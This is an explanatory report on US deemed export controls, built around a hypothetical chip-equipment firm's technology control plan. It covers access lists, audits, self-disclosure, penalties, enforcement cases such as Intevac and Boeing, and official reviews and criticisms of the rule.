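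If the project has 2,400 files and an engineer needs five minutes to check each one, separating them would take 200 hours, or about $19,000 at the $195,000 a year the firm spends on an engineer. Keeping one engineer for a year on work worth half of what the firm spends on them loses the firm about $98,000. Separating the files would pay for itself within a year if it recovered a fifth of that loss, not counting the time needed to label new files.

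A partition can be separate rooms or permissions on a shared server. Unlike permissions, rooms protect conversations and whiteboards, but they split up a team that needs to work together. Permissions are easier to change and leave a better record of access. The etcher firm probably needs permissions for its recipes and a closed room for its open chambers. If it has only one laboratory, it can reserve certain hours for controlled work and clear the benches afterward.

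### Controlling projects or files

With project-level control, everyone on the project can open everything in it. Managers understand this, and an auditor can check it in an afternoon. But projects grow, and someone who joins to fix a pump gets the recipes too, and may keep them after moving to another team.

File-level control is more exact but depends on hundreds of small decisions. DTSA uses this approach for documents that companies send to foreign partners. Each document gets its own number, and a log records what the company exported, when and to whom. That is manageable for the papers in a satellite program, but engineers who save dozens of drafts a week would soon stop logging them.

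Labeling by folder is a reasonable compromise. The etcher firm could keep one folder for each controlled process and treat everything inside as controlled. Some uncontrolled files would be restricted too, but engineers would have far fewer labels to get wrong.

### Who approves access

Central staff at Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* office decide whether a project needs a plan, help write it and review changes. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette makes the project leader responsible for carrying out an approved plan, with help from the export control officer. A central office applies the same standard to everyone and has no product deadline to meet, but the project leader knows who is actually working on the project.

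The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) limits who can approve access. The head of a field office may delegate approval authority to a laboratory director, who may delegate it to other employees who are US citizens, but those employees can't delegate it further. Each laboratory must also keep the number of foreign nationals per host reasonable. If relevant new information about a person emerges, the laboratory has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke that person's access.

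The etcher firm can divide the work similarly. The export officer decides who goes on each list, because that is a legal question. Team leaders watch what happens in the laboratory and can remove someone from a list at once, but they can't add anyone.

### A one-page plan for the etcher firm

Suppose 120 people work at the Oregon site. The plan could begin with this table, in which each person belongs to one group.

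| Access group | People | What they can open | List review | Log check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General staff | 70 | No controlled files | At every job change | Monthly search of open folders for stray controlled files |
| Etcher engineers | 32 | All 3E001 folders | January, April, July and October 15 | Monthly |
| Licensed engineer | 1 | The folder for one etching step | Same four dates, plus license dates | Weekly |
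| Military project | 14 | 3E001 folders and ITAR technical data | The 15th of each month | Monthly |
| System administrators | 3 | Everything, including the permissions | The 15th of each month | Weekly, by someone outside IT |

Of the 32 etcher engineers, 27 need no license, and the other five are covered by License Exception TSR and have written assurances on file. No one on the military project is a foreign person, and neither are any of the administrators. The administrators get the closest checks because they could change the permissions and later restore them.

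The rest of the page gives the rules:

- The chief executive signs the plan each January, and the export officer runs it with a named deputy.
- The development laboratory and assembly floor have card readers. Visitors need an escort who has walked the route beforehand.
- Before showing a controlled file at a meeting, the host checks the names of everyone in the room and on the call, and stops if someone joins late.
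- Nobody gets access until the export officer has shown them which folders are controlled.
- The licensed engineer's access ends on the expiry date of the visa, work authorization or license, whichever comes first. The firm reports to BIS on September 27 of the license's first full year and applies for a new license by the following March 1.
- On an employee's last day, IT closes the account and the export officer holds an exit briefing. If the employee had a license, the firm also reports the departure to BIS, with the reason and any new employer if it knows them.
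- Anyone who finds a mistake tells the export officer the same day. The officer closes the access and saves the logs.

The log checks need some automation. If the 46 people in the etcher and military groups each open 15 controlled files a day, they generate about 14,500 entries in a month of 21 working days, which is more than anyone will read. Software can pick out entries from people who aren't on the list, accounts that should have been closed, and anyone who opens more than 100 files in a day. The export officer reads those and a random sample of 50 others. The licensed engineer generates only about 75 entries a week, so the officer can read every one.

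### How an auditor tests a plan

An auditor can't tell from the written plan alone whether a firm follows it. The government's *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)* for defense contractors has blanks for the company's name and address, and a firm could fill them in without checking that the rest of the plan fits its building. Using a template's headings does no harm, but the auditor should worry if the plan describes a badge system the firm doesn't have. A version number and date, which Texas A&M University's *TCP Template* includes, help establish which rules applied when something went wrong.

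DDTC's guidelines call for interviews and access to documents and IT systems, with site visits where appropriate. At the etcher firm, the auditor could check whether anyone who left in the past year still has a working account, then pick ten recipes and check that the people who can open them on the server match those in the table. The auditor might begin an interview with an engineer by asking what happens when a colleague joins a video call late. If the engineer has to look up the answer, the training probably hasn't worked.

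Records of mistakes suggest that a technology control plan is working. With 14,500 file openings a month, some should look odd, and there should be notes showing who looked into them and what changed. A year with no recorded mistakes more likely means that nobody checked. Training sheets that everyone signed in the week before the audit also suggest that the plan was neglected.

There is little public evidence on how well firms follow their plans. BIS complains about "no change" reports, which show one common lapse, but doesn't count them. According to a commentary co-written by Cotoia, a State Department official described a "precipitous increase" in disclosures about foreign employees who had unauthorized access to ITAR technical data. The increase may mean that more firms are breaking the rules, or that more are checking their logs and disclosing what they find.

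With the chief executive's permission, an auditor can test the controls by putting a dummy file marked 3E001 in an open folder and opening it from an ordinary account. Under the etcher firm's plan, the export officer should find the file in the next monthly search and ask who put it there.

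## Finding, disclosing and punishing violations

Suppose the etcher firm's monthly search finds a real stray folder instead of an auditor's dummy file. An engineer had copied six 3E001 recipes into it for a presentation, and the server log shows that the licensed Chinese engineer later opened all six. The license covers one etching step, and these recipes are for others. The firm has probably made six illegal exports, and it has to decide whom to tell.

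### How violations come to light

Firms find many violations through their own checks, but a visa filing can also reveal one. For example, a foreign graduate might work at the etcher firm for a year on a student visa before the firm petitions for an H-1B. When the firm prepares the export certification for the petition, it may discover that the graduate has been reading controlled recipes since the first week.

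A company buying the etcher firm could find the same thing by comparing the staff list with the access logs. It has a reason to check, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) typically won't hold an acquired business's earlier violations against the buyer when settling later cases if the buyer took reasonable steps to uncover, correct and disclose them. BIS doesn't promise to forgive the violations themselves, however.

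Anyone can also tip off BIS, including a competitor or a departing engineer. BIS may reduce a firm's penalty if the firm's earlier tips led to cases against others.

### Liability without knowledge

The basic offense, in § 764.2(a) of the EAR, is doing anything the regulations prohibit. The provision, as reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, doesn't mention knowledge or intent. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it means BIS can impose a civil penalty on a firm that didn't know it was breaking the rules.

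KPMG (2026) describes a recent case involving goods rather than employees. A manufacturer with no formal compliance program sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. The manufacturer told BIS it hadn't known it needed a license, and it stopped the sales once BIS informed it. BIS still imposed a $1.7 million penalty, more than four times the value of the sales, but suspended the full amount during a one-year probation.

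Under § 764.2(e), a firm may not store, use or transfer an item if it knows that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with that item. Read literally, this rule could stop the etcher firm from using its own six recipes now that it knows an unauthorized person has read them. A firm that discloses a violation can ask BIS for permission to continue these activities, and would be wise to do so.

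A violation is a crime only if it is willful. A manager who shares a recipe knowing that this is illegal can go to prison. If an engineer carelessly leaves the recipe in an open folder, the mistake may still cost the firm money.

### The maximum penalties

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, per violation | $374,474 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater |
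| Criminal, per willful violation | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |

The EAR penalty amounts come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. The ITAR's civil penalty amount is in § 127.10, which CustomsMobile's *Civil penalty* reproduces. Stony Brook University lists the ITAR's criminal penalties.

The civil penalty amounts date from January 2025. Agencies normally raise them for inflation every year, but the 2025 government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price data needed for the adjustment. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising in practice and that pending legislation could increase fines further.

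For some firms, a denial order from BIS would be worse than a fine. The order bars a company from taking part in any transaction under the EAR and bars everyone else from exporting with it. An equipment maker that sells mostly to foreign chip factories might not survive one. The Defense Department can also suspend a violator from government contracts.

### Reporting a violation to BIS

A voluntary self-disclosure goes to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. The current procedure, which BIS adopted in September 2024, depends on how serious the violation is.

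For a minor or technical violation, the firm emails BIS a short account of what happened, who was involved, and the number, classification and value of the items. It can combine a quarter's violations into one submission. BIS generally responds within 60 days by taking no action or sending a warning letter.

A violation is significant if it involves an aggravating factor such as recklessness, concealment or a pattern of similar conduct. For these, the firm goes through a longer process:

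1. It notifies BIS as soon as possible, with a brief description and a contact person.
2. It reviews its other exports where it suspects violations. BIS recommends going back five years.
3. Within 180 days, it sends a full account of how and when the violations occurred, everyone involved, the ECCNs and values, any mitigating circumstances, and what it has done to prevent a repeat.
4. It attaches the supporting documents, and an official certifies that the account is true.

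A firm that is unsure which procedure applies should use the longer one. The etcher firm might think the release of its six recipes was a single careless mistake, but it can't know until it has checked whether the engineer opened other files and whether anyone else used the folder.

Senior management must authorize the disclosure, so a firm gets no credit if an export officer reports without permission. The firm also gets no credit if the government has already learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry.

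### How disclosure changes the penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts from a base penalty and then adjusts it for the circumstances. The base depends on whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers the case "egregious", a judgment that rests mainly on willfulness, awareness and harm to national security or foreign policy. The table applies this formula to the six recipes, assuming that BIS charges six violations and values each recipe at $50,000.

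| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Firm disclosed | Up to $150,000 (half the transaction value) | Up to $1,123,422 (half the statutory maximum) |
| Firm did not disclose | Up to $300,000 (the transaction value) | Up to $2,246,844 (the statutory maximum) |

The $50,000 is the weakest part of this calculation. BIS designed the formula around invoices, but an engineer opening a file doesn't generate one. On a license application, the firm values the technology at $1 per employee. When there is no clear price, BIS may use the market value of the items or the economic benefit to the firm, and for a process recipe either could be almost any amount. A firm therefore can't predict its penalty for a deemed export nearly as well as for a shipment of cameras.

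The 50 percent discount is a weak reason to disclose. Based on the penalty alone, a firm that thinks BIS has less than an even chance of finding out would expect to pay less by keeping quiet. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may be more inclined to handle violations internally if the government gets tougher on those that come forward.

Other parts of the policy favor disclosure. BIS often closes cases of simple carelessness with a no-action or warning letter, so a company that discloses one may not be fined. Failing to disclose is not a separate violation, but BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A violation is also hard to hide when the engineer, the export officer and the IT department all know about it.

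BIS also reduces penalties when it would probably have approved a license. This could help a company that shared technology with a British engineer, but less so if the engineer was Chinese and BIS usually refuses to license that technology for China.

### Telling the State and Justice Departments

Firms can voluntarily disclose ITAR violations to DDTC. Under § 127.12, a firm generally has 60 days after its first notice to send the full disclosure, a third of the time BIS allows. But § 126.1 requires anyone who learns of an unauthorized transfer to a proscribed country, such as China, to inform DDTC immediately. If a Chinese engineer opened a drawing for the etcher firm's military project, the firm would have to report it.

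If the conduct may have been criminal, the firm also has to consider disclosing it to the Justice Department. Under a policy issued in March 2026, prosecutors will generally decline to charge a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Mondaq's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* warns that telling only BIS or DDTC doesn't count as disclosure to the Justice Department. A firm that reports only to those agencies could therefore lose this protection.

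In June 2026, Germany's Bosch became the first company that the Justice Department's National Security Division declined to prosecute under the new corporate enforcement policy. BIS still imposed a $36 million civil penalty for related exports to a Chinese party on the Entity List, according to *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026).

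The timing of a disclosure also affects the outcome. Extreme Networks, which had sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer, came forward when it expected press coverage. That was too late to escape without a penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The company avoided prosecution but paid about $976,000.

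### Intevac and the Russian engineer

The clearest deemed export case is against Intevac, a California company that makes equipment for manufacturing hard disks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc.*, the company gave a Russian engineer a login to a server that held drawings, blueprints and part numbers classified under 3E001. The engineer had access from January to May 2007 without a license.

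Intevac discovered the problem and applied for a license on June 5, 2007, but didn't stop the access. BIS identified three more releases, on June 25, July 12 and August 27, that occurred before it granted the license on September 20. BIS charged the first four months of access as one violation, a charge that didn't require knowledge of a violation. It charged each later release separately, as storing technology with knowledge of a violation. A fifth charge concerned an ordinary export in 2010, when an employee of Intevac's Chinese subsidiary used a login to open a file on the California server.

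Intevac voluntarily told the government that it had released technology to the Russian engineer, and settled in February 2014 for $115,000 without admitting or denying the charges. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) treated the engineer's continued access as an aggravating factor. The government did grant a license for this engineer to see the technology, so the releases may have done little harm, but a license doesn't excuse releases made before it was granted.

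The order was controversial among export lawyers because BIS described the password itself as the means of release. Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"* (2014) described this approach as aggressive, and the Export Law Blog argued that handing over a password didn't meet BIS's own definition of a release.

The critics' objection had merit, and BIS's 2016 definitions largely resolved it. BIS would now have to show either that the engineer saw the drawings or that Intevac provided the password knowing that the engineer would see them. BIS could probably prove knowledge easily for the three later releases, since Intevac had already applied for the license.

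### Professor Roth

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, is the best-known person to go to prison for sharing technical data with foreign colleagues in the United States. Roth worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma actuators, devices that use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data, and in 2006 he took project material to China.

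The university's export control officer warned Roth before the trip that the data was controlled. A jury convicted him under the Arms Export Control Act in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Roth appealed over the meaning of "willfully," and in 2011 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. An engineer who ignores an export officer's warning therefore can't count on the defense that he or she never read the list.

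### Large ITAR settlements

In February 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged ITAR violations, many of them involving foreign employees and contractors. In one set, three foreign employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded technical data from a company library 25 times between 2013 and 2017. Boeing had disclosed all the violations voluntarily, and the State Department let it spend $24 million of the penalty on compliance.

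Later that year Precision Castparts, which makes metal parts for aircraft, paid $3 million over 24 alleged releases of technical data to foreign employees at its American plants. That is $125,000 per violation, compared with $23,000 for Intevac. The comparison is rough because the cases were a decade apart and handled by different agencies, but it fits the State Department's reputation for tougher enforcement. Wiggin and Dana's *Commerce Department Hints at Broadening Export Enforcement* suggested in 2014 that Commerce was moving in the same direction.

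### BIS's 2026 cases

BIS's prominent cases this year have concerned exports to other countries rather than employees in the United States. In the largest, Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay the statutory maximum of $252.5 million over transactions worth about $126 million. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) explains that BIS rejected the view that equipment begun in the United States becomes foreign-made when a company finishes assembling and testing it abroad with few foreign parts. Wrongly concluding that American rules don't apply can therefore be as expensive as using the wrong ECCN.

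In two smaller cases, BIS fined firms that had disclosed their own violations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) reports that Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million after disclosing 19 alleged violations involving thermal cameras. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Exyte, which also disclosed its violations, paid $1.5 million when the maximum penalty was more than $5 million. Troutman Pepper Locke concludes from the Exyte case that BIS will fine even firms that disclose when a case involves a major policy concern such as semiconductors, especially if their compliance programs are weak. The etcher firm should therefore assume it could be fined even if it discloses a violation.

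One order is closer to the problem of shared files. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalties Issued for Export Violations* describes a penalty of nearly $375,000 against a company that BIS charged with uploading specifications for an item controlled for national security. That is about the fixed maximum for a single violation and more than three times what Intevac paid for five violations.

### Recurring mistakes

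Intevac made its worst mistake, a small administrative one, when it applied for the engineer's license but left the engineer's account open. This can happen because the people who prepare applications often don't control the server, and the engineer's manager wants the work to continue. A firm can prevent it by requiring the export officer to confirm that access is closed before the application is filed.

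When a company keeps controlled files in shared storage, one wrong permission can cause both domestic and foreign violations. At Intevac and Boeing, employees abroad could reach such files through a company system.

A classification error can have even wider effects, because every later decision relies on the classification. In August 2024 the defense company RTX agreed to pay $200 million to settle 750 alleged ITAR violations, many of which followed from misclassified products. If the etcher firm marks a 3E001 recipe as EAR99, its access list and log checks will let the wrong people read it even if they work as designed. BIS does take into account that a single inadvertent misclassification can cause many violations.

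Contractors are easy to overlook because the personnel office may have no file on them. A temporary IT worker can have broader access than any engineer at the firm. The staffing agency has checked the worker's permission to work but knows nothing about the recipes.

### How many cases involve only employees

Very few public cases involve employee access alone. Of those described here, only the Precision Castparts settlement does. Four of the five charges against Intevac concerned its Russian engineer, but the fifth concerned an export to China. Roth also took material abroad, and the Boeing settlement covered many other transfers.

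The small number of cases doesn't show that firms comply. BIS publishes charging letters and settlement orders, but its disclosure rules don't require it to publish warning or no-action letters, and many careless releases probably end with one of those. Deemed exports are also hard to detect from outside, because a conversation in a laboratory may leave no record, whereas a shipment leaves an invoice and a customs filing.

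The small number of cases doesn't show widespread evasion either. BIS may have so few because most firms obey the rule, because it prefers to pursue large shipments to China, or because its 2022 exclusion made many releases of advanced chip technology legal.

The published cases also overrepresent firms that look for problems. Intevac, Boeing and Precision Castparts all reported themselves, which they could do only because someone had checked. A competitor that keeps no logs could have made the same mistakes for years without appearing in any published case.

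## Evidence on whether the rule works, and its critics

Published penalties can't show how often firms break the rule, so auditors have compared the number of licenses with the number of foreign engineers and asked whether anyone inspects the firms that hold licenses. The rule is meant to keep technology from foreign militaries, but none of the official reviews described here measured how much it has kept from them.

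It would be very hard to measure how well the rule prevents leaks, because nobody can tell whether an engineer who never saw a controlled technology would have passed it on. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee wrote that there is no definitive way to know in advance whether a control will prevent a leak or only stop a talented foreigner from contributing. The harm from leaks is no easier to measure. GAO's 2006 report on universities, *Export Controls*, cites an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost" on the United States.

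### Licenses compared with visas

*Export Controls* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 1.05 million H-1B visas that went to nationals of 13 "countries of concern" from fiscal 2004 to 2009. The visas were for work in engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences. In the same six years, Commerce licensed releases of technology to 3,178 people from those countries, or one person for every 330 visas.

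GAO acknowledged that many visa holders need no license. Commerce added that a license exception covers nationals of three of the 13 countries, which probably explains much of the gap. About 818,000 of the visas went to nationals of one country, which had only 444 licensed people. GAO didn't name the country, but it is almost certainly India, whose nationals can often use the exception. Excluding that country, there was one licensed person for every 84 visas.

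Even the corrected ratio can't show whether enough firms applied for licenses. Commerce thought the total was about right because roughly 0.3 percent of US exports need a license and 0.3 percent of these visa holders had one. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two shares should match. A reason is hard to think of, since most exports are ordinary goods, while GAO had counted only visa holders in technical occupations.

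The concentration of applications among a few companies is better evidence that some firms were not applying. Four companies filed more than 60 percent of the deemed export applications in fiscal 2003, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004). A few years later, the advisory committee found that three companies accounted for 54 percent. Those companies may have held an unusual amount of controlled technology, but many other American firms employed foreign engineers in electronics and computing.

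Ignorance of the rule is a likely explanation. GAO's auditors met representatives of 33 companies, universities and other organizations in Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Most of them said many small and mid-size companies, especially in biotechnology, didn't know about the requirement. The 33 were not a random sample, but the officials who enforce the rule told GAO the same thing.

GAO recommended that Commerce assess how many visa holders should have had licenses, perhaps by checking a sample of visa files, and Commerce agreed. A sample would be far more useful than another comparison of totals because it could produce a rate of noncompliance.

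### Whether anyone checks

An earlier GAO report, *Export Controls* (2002), drew on a year of licensing data and interviews with agents at all eight Commerce enforcement field offices and officials at 11 firms with licenses. In fiscal 2001, Commerce approved 822 deemed export applications and rejected three. It relied on license conditions, rather than refusals, to keep sensitive technology from foreign employees. Defense Department officials told GAO that without those conditions they would recommend rejecting many applications.

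But Commerce rarely visited firms to see whether they followed the conditions. Its officials said the system assumes firms are honest. They also said enforcement staff couldn't tell whether a chip's features were smaller than a license allowed, and couldn't monitor conversations between colleagues. In its formal reply, Commerce said its monitoring was effective because it checked that firms had submitted their control plans and visited some of them. GAO found no evidence of visits to verify compliance with deemed export licenses.

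GAO asked Commerce to set up risk-based inspections and replace any license conditions it couldn't enforce. The Inspector General also called for a compliance program in 2004. BIS started one in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing budget constraints and other priorities. In 2023, the Inspector General was still criticizing the failure to check safeguards.

Commerce also did less over time to find firms that should have applied. In fiscal 2001 it screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and sent 160 leads to its field offices, but it couldn't tell GAO what had happened to every lead. It did not screen people already in the country who switched to H-1B status, and GAO counted at least 15,000 such people from countries of concern in technical fields alone.

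By fiscal 2009, Commerce was screening only 150 visa applications and had found one lead. Officials said that following up on intelligence produced better investigations than mass screening, but they gave GAO no documents to support this. They may be right, since mass screening had found only one lead in about 340 applications.

### The dispute over birthplace and "use"

The Inspector General's 2004 report started a two-year argument about whom and what the rule should cover. Its inspectors interviewed officials, visited nine universities and spoke to compliance staff or lawyers at three technology companies and two defense contractors. They also selected 111 licenses for closer study, but BIS couldn't supply the supporting documents because of technical problems. The report is therefore stronger on the wording of the regulations than on what license holders did.

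BIS's test uses a foreign employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Inspector General objected that an Iranian who became Canadian could therefore skip the background check that comes with a license application, even while remaining an Iranian citizen. The Inspector General recommended requiring a license whenever the technology was controlled for the employee's country of birth.

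The other recommendation concerned "use" technology, which BIS defines as information covering all six activities from operation to refurbishing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General argued that hardly anyone does all six, so the control almost never applies. Its example was the fermenter, a tank that grows microorganisms and can also serve a biological weapons program. Controls start at a capacity of 20 liters, and two of the nine universities had fermenters of 250 and 300 liters, usually open to any student or researcher.

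The Inspector General wanted any one of the six activities to be enough to meet the definition. The Defense Department's technology security office already read it that way, and senior BIS officials agreed when the inspectors presented their findings.

Universities objected within months. COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), which two university associations issued jointly, pointed out that the control list includes routine equipment such as fermenters and GPS devices. Universities would have to track this equipment across campus and keep unlicensed foreign students away from it, while retailers could sell controlled equipment without such restrictions.

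BIS asked for public comments in March 2005 and summarized them in its withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2006). Commenters included 88 academic institutions but only 22 companies, although trade associations also spoke for industry. Almost all opposed the birthplace test. They argued that people declare loyalty to a country by becoming citizens, not by being born there. Companies also feared that sorting employees by birthplace would violate anti-discrimination and privacy laws in the United States and abroad.

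Many commenters on "use" warned that a foreign student would need a license merely to operate a controlled machine. Several added that the Inspector General had not found any illegal transfers of "use" technology.

The opponents' evidence had gaps too. Many opponents reported how many foreign nationals were in their organizations, but they generally didn't report how many items had controlled "use" technology. BIS therefore had no good way to estimate how many new licenses the change would require. Some companies expected little effect because they already treated any one of the six activities as "use".

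BIS withdrew both ideas on May 31, 2006. It said citizenship or permanent residency shows a "declarative assertion of affiliation", which matters more than the "mere geographical circumstances of birth". It also kept the definition of "use" and promised more outreach.

BIS was right that birthplace is weak evidence of a person's loyalties, but that didn't address the concern about dual citizens. BIS could have counted every citizenship a person currently holds without considering birthplace.

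The confusion over "use" also continued. In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, asked whether foreign scientists in its new high-security laboratories needed licenses. According to GAO, Commerce told it to apply, and NIH filed 37 applications over 17 months. Commerce also asked NIH to explain why scientists had worked there without licenses. In December 2009 a Commerce official told NIH verbally that it didn't need to apply for any more licenses, although the definition hadn't changed. If a large federal agency couldn't get a reliable answer from Commerce, a small biotechnology company probably couldn't have either.

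### The 2007 proposal to replace the rule

After withdrawing the changes, BIS left the broader questions to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin. Its members included a former deputy director of the CIA, several university leaders and the chief executive of Applied Materials, so some worked for institutions that had to comply with the rule. The committee heard testimony at six meetings around the country and unanimously called for an entirely new approach.

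It proposed "high walls" around a small number of militarily important technologies and far fewer controls on the rest. The government would ask these questions in order:

1. Do the person's loyalties lie with a country of concern? If so, refuse.
2. Is the information classified? If so, refuse in all but exceptional cases.
3. Does it have a truly significant military application? If so, refuse.
4. Is it readily available outside the United States? If so, no license is normally needed.
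5. Is the work fundamental research? If so, no license is needed.
6. Is the organization a "Trusted Entity"? If so, it may decide for itself.
7. If none of these settles the matter, does the harm from sharing the information outweigh the benefit?

To become a Trusted Entity, a company or university would need a good compliance record and a training program. It would also have to tell the government who received controlled information, report violations immediately and accept an annual audit. In return, it could move staff and knowledge between its laboratories, including those of subsidiaries it controlled abroad, without a separate license for each person.

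This process would be looser than the current rule for most technology but stricter for the most sensitive. Suppose the etcher firm wants to show a Chinese engineer a recipe. If the government decided the recipe was militarily significant, it would refuse, whereas under the current rule BIS can grant a license with conditions. If the recipe was valuable but not militarily significant, a firm with Trusted Entity status could decide for itself whether to share it.

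In February 2008, twelve business organizations wrote to the commerce secretary questioning whether the proposals were practical, according to NFTC (2008), the trade council that co-led the effort. The Bureau of Industry and Security said some proposals would need support from other agencies.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, argued in *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) that export controls and visa rules designed for the Cold War were now damaging American security and the economy.

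The table shows what happened to the main recommendations of the official reviews.

| Recommendation | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use immigration data to find unlicensed releases | GAO, 2002 | Employers now certify on the visa petition whether they need a license |
| Inspect license holders | GAO, 2002; Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2004 | BIS ran a program for two years, then dropped it |
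| Base licenses on country of birth | Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2004 | BIS refused |
| Let any one of six activities count as "use" | Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2004 | BIS refused |
| Replace the licensing process | Deemed Export Advisory Committee, 2007 | Firms still apply for individual licenses |
| Reach firms that don't apply | All four reviews, in some form | BIS held seminars, but its 2007–2008 campaign reached about 11 percent of its targets |

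The certification on the visa petition may be the most useful of these changes, because it makes an employer consider the rule before a foreign engineer starts work. But when the government approved it in 2010, the immigration agency couldn't track the answers electronically, which made it harder for Commerce to use them to find firms that should have applied for a license.

### Nationality as a measure of risk

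Critics say nationality is a poor guide to who will leak technology. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee observed that most of the export violations it knew of, counting all types, involved US citizens, whom the deemed export rule does not cover. However, citizens presumably also handle most exports, which weakens this evidence.

Defenders of the rule can cite 2005 testimony by the head of US counterintelligence that some countries run organized programs in which their citizens collect American technology while working or studying in the United States. GAO found that nine of the 16 deemed export investigations that led to penalties from fiscal 2004 to 2009 involved nationals of one country. But firms need licenses mainly for people from certain countries, so most violations will involve those nationalities whether or not their citizens are more likely to leak anything.

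A better defense is that nationality only triggers a review, in which officials can judge the individual. From fiscal 2000 to 2003, BIS approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals, despite a general policy of refusing exports to those countries. The Inspector General questioned whether these approvals were consistent with the rule, but they show that officials were willing to consider more than nationality.

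It is less clear whether the reviews could identify a dangerous applicant. BIS checked names against a CIA database, but had never found any adverse information there when the Inspector General asked. The CIA had stopped reviewing applications in October 2001 because it had found so little. FBI checks found some adverse information. Perhaps few applicants posed a risk, but a name check would also miss anyone who had not yet attracted attention.

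The committee wanted to consider where a person was born, where they had lived and what they had done. But the government would have to assess each person's probable loyalty, normally within 30 days, and the person would pass if it didn't respond in time. A rushed judgment about loyalty could easily be less reliable than a test based on citizenship, and harder for the applicant to challenge.

### The green card

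The deemed export rule stops applying to a Chinese engineer who gets a green card, although the engineer is no less likely to return to China than before. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General raised this exemption in 1999, 2000 and 2004. It noted that permanent residents never have to become citizens and can travel home freely. BIS took the Inspector General's concerns about exemptions to the National Security Council in 2000, but nothing came of it. The export lawyer Burns (2007) pointed out that the 2007 committee's report left unclear whether green-card holders should remain exempt.

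The exemption assumes that permanent residents will probably stay. Commerce officials similarly told GAO in 2002 that almost all foreign nationals with deemed export licenses planned to remain, but they had no data on how many had gone home. The government could fill this gap using only the departure records of a few thousand people.

Until 1994, the regulation covered a release inside the United States if the person sharing the data knew or intended that it would leave the country. Under that wording, the recipient's green card would not have exempted a firm that knew its recipe was going to China. The Inspector General tried to find out why the government had changed the text, but BIS had very little information about it.

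If the exemption were removed, firms would need licenses for many long-settled employees, and the law against citizenship discrimination protects most of them. Congress would probably have to change that law as well as the export rules.

### Knowledge that leaves with people

An engineer who learns controlled technology under a license can later resign and take that knowledge home to Shanghai. The engineer has signed a promise not to pass the technology on, but the United States would find it hard to enforce that promise there. Critics conclude that the rule can't control knowledge at all.

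This goes too far, because the rule can still limit how much the engineer learns. Someone who worked on one etching step can't reproduce the whole machine from memory. But that protection comes almost entirely from the license conditions, which Commerce told GAO it couldn't fully monitor. The committee also noticed that two people could each learn three of the six "use" activities and combine what they knew without either needing a license.

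### Technology available abroad

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee believed that even a perfect American control system would not keep most technology from an enemy, who could get it elsewhere. It listed fields in which other countries already led, such as polymer composites in Germany and bulk metallic glass in Japan. If a Chinese company can learn a process from a German one, withholding it from a Chinese engineer in Oregon deprives the American firm of a good employee without keeping the process out of China.

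The strength of the argument depends on the technology, however, and the committee's list of fields didn't show which controlled items were available abroad. Under the export law of the time, technology counted as available only if a controlled country could get it without restriction, in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality. If a company has only two competitors that can make a certain etcher, and both also face export controls, the know-how doesn't meet that test. Japan and Australia now control some transfers to foreign nationals on their own soil, so the argument is probably weaker for some technologies than it was in 2007. It is still strong for older technology that remains on the control list because nobody has removed it.

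The committee wanted outside experts to review the whole list every year, with the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep an item. Industry had been little help in shortening the list. When the government once asked companies which technologies should stay on it, their combined answers totaled more than 600 pages because every company insisted that its own technology was critical.

### Whether the rule drives away talent

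The committee cited figures showing that by 2007 noncitizens were earning about two-thirds of the engineering doctorates from American universities. Universities and firms told BIS that more restrictions would make foreign researchers feel unwelcome and that a decline in their numbers was already hurting the economy. The committee warned that companies could move their research abroad and that jobs would follow.

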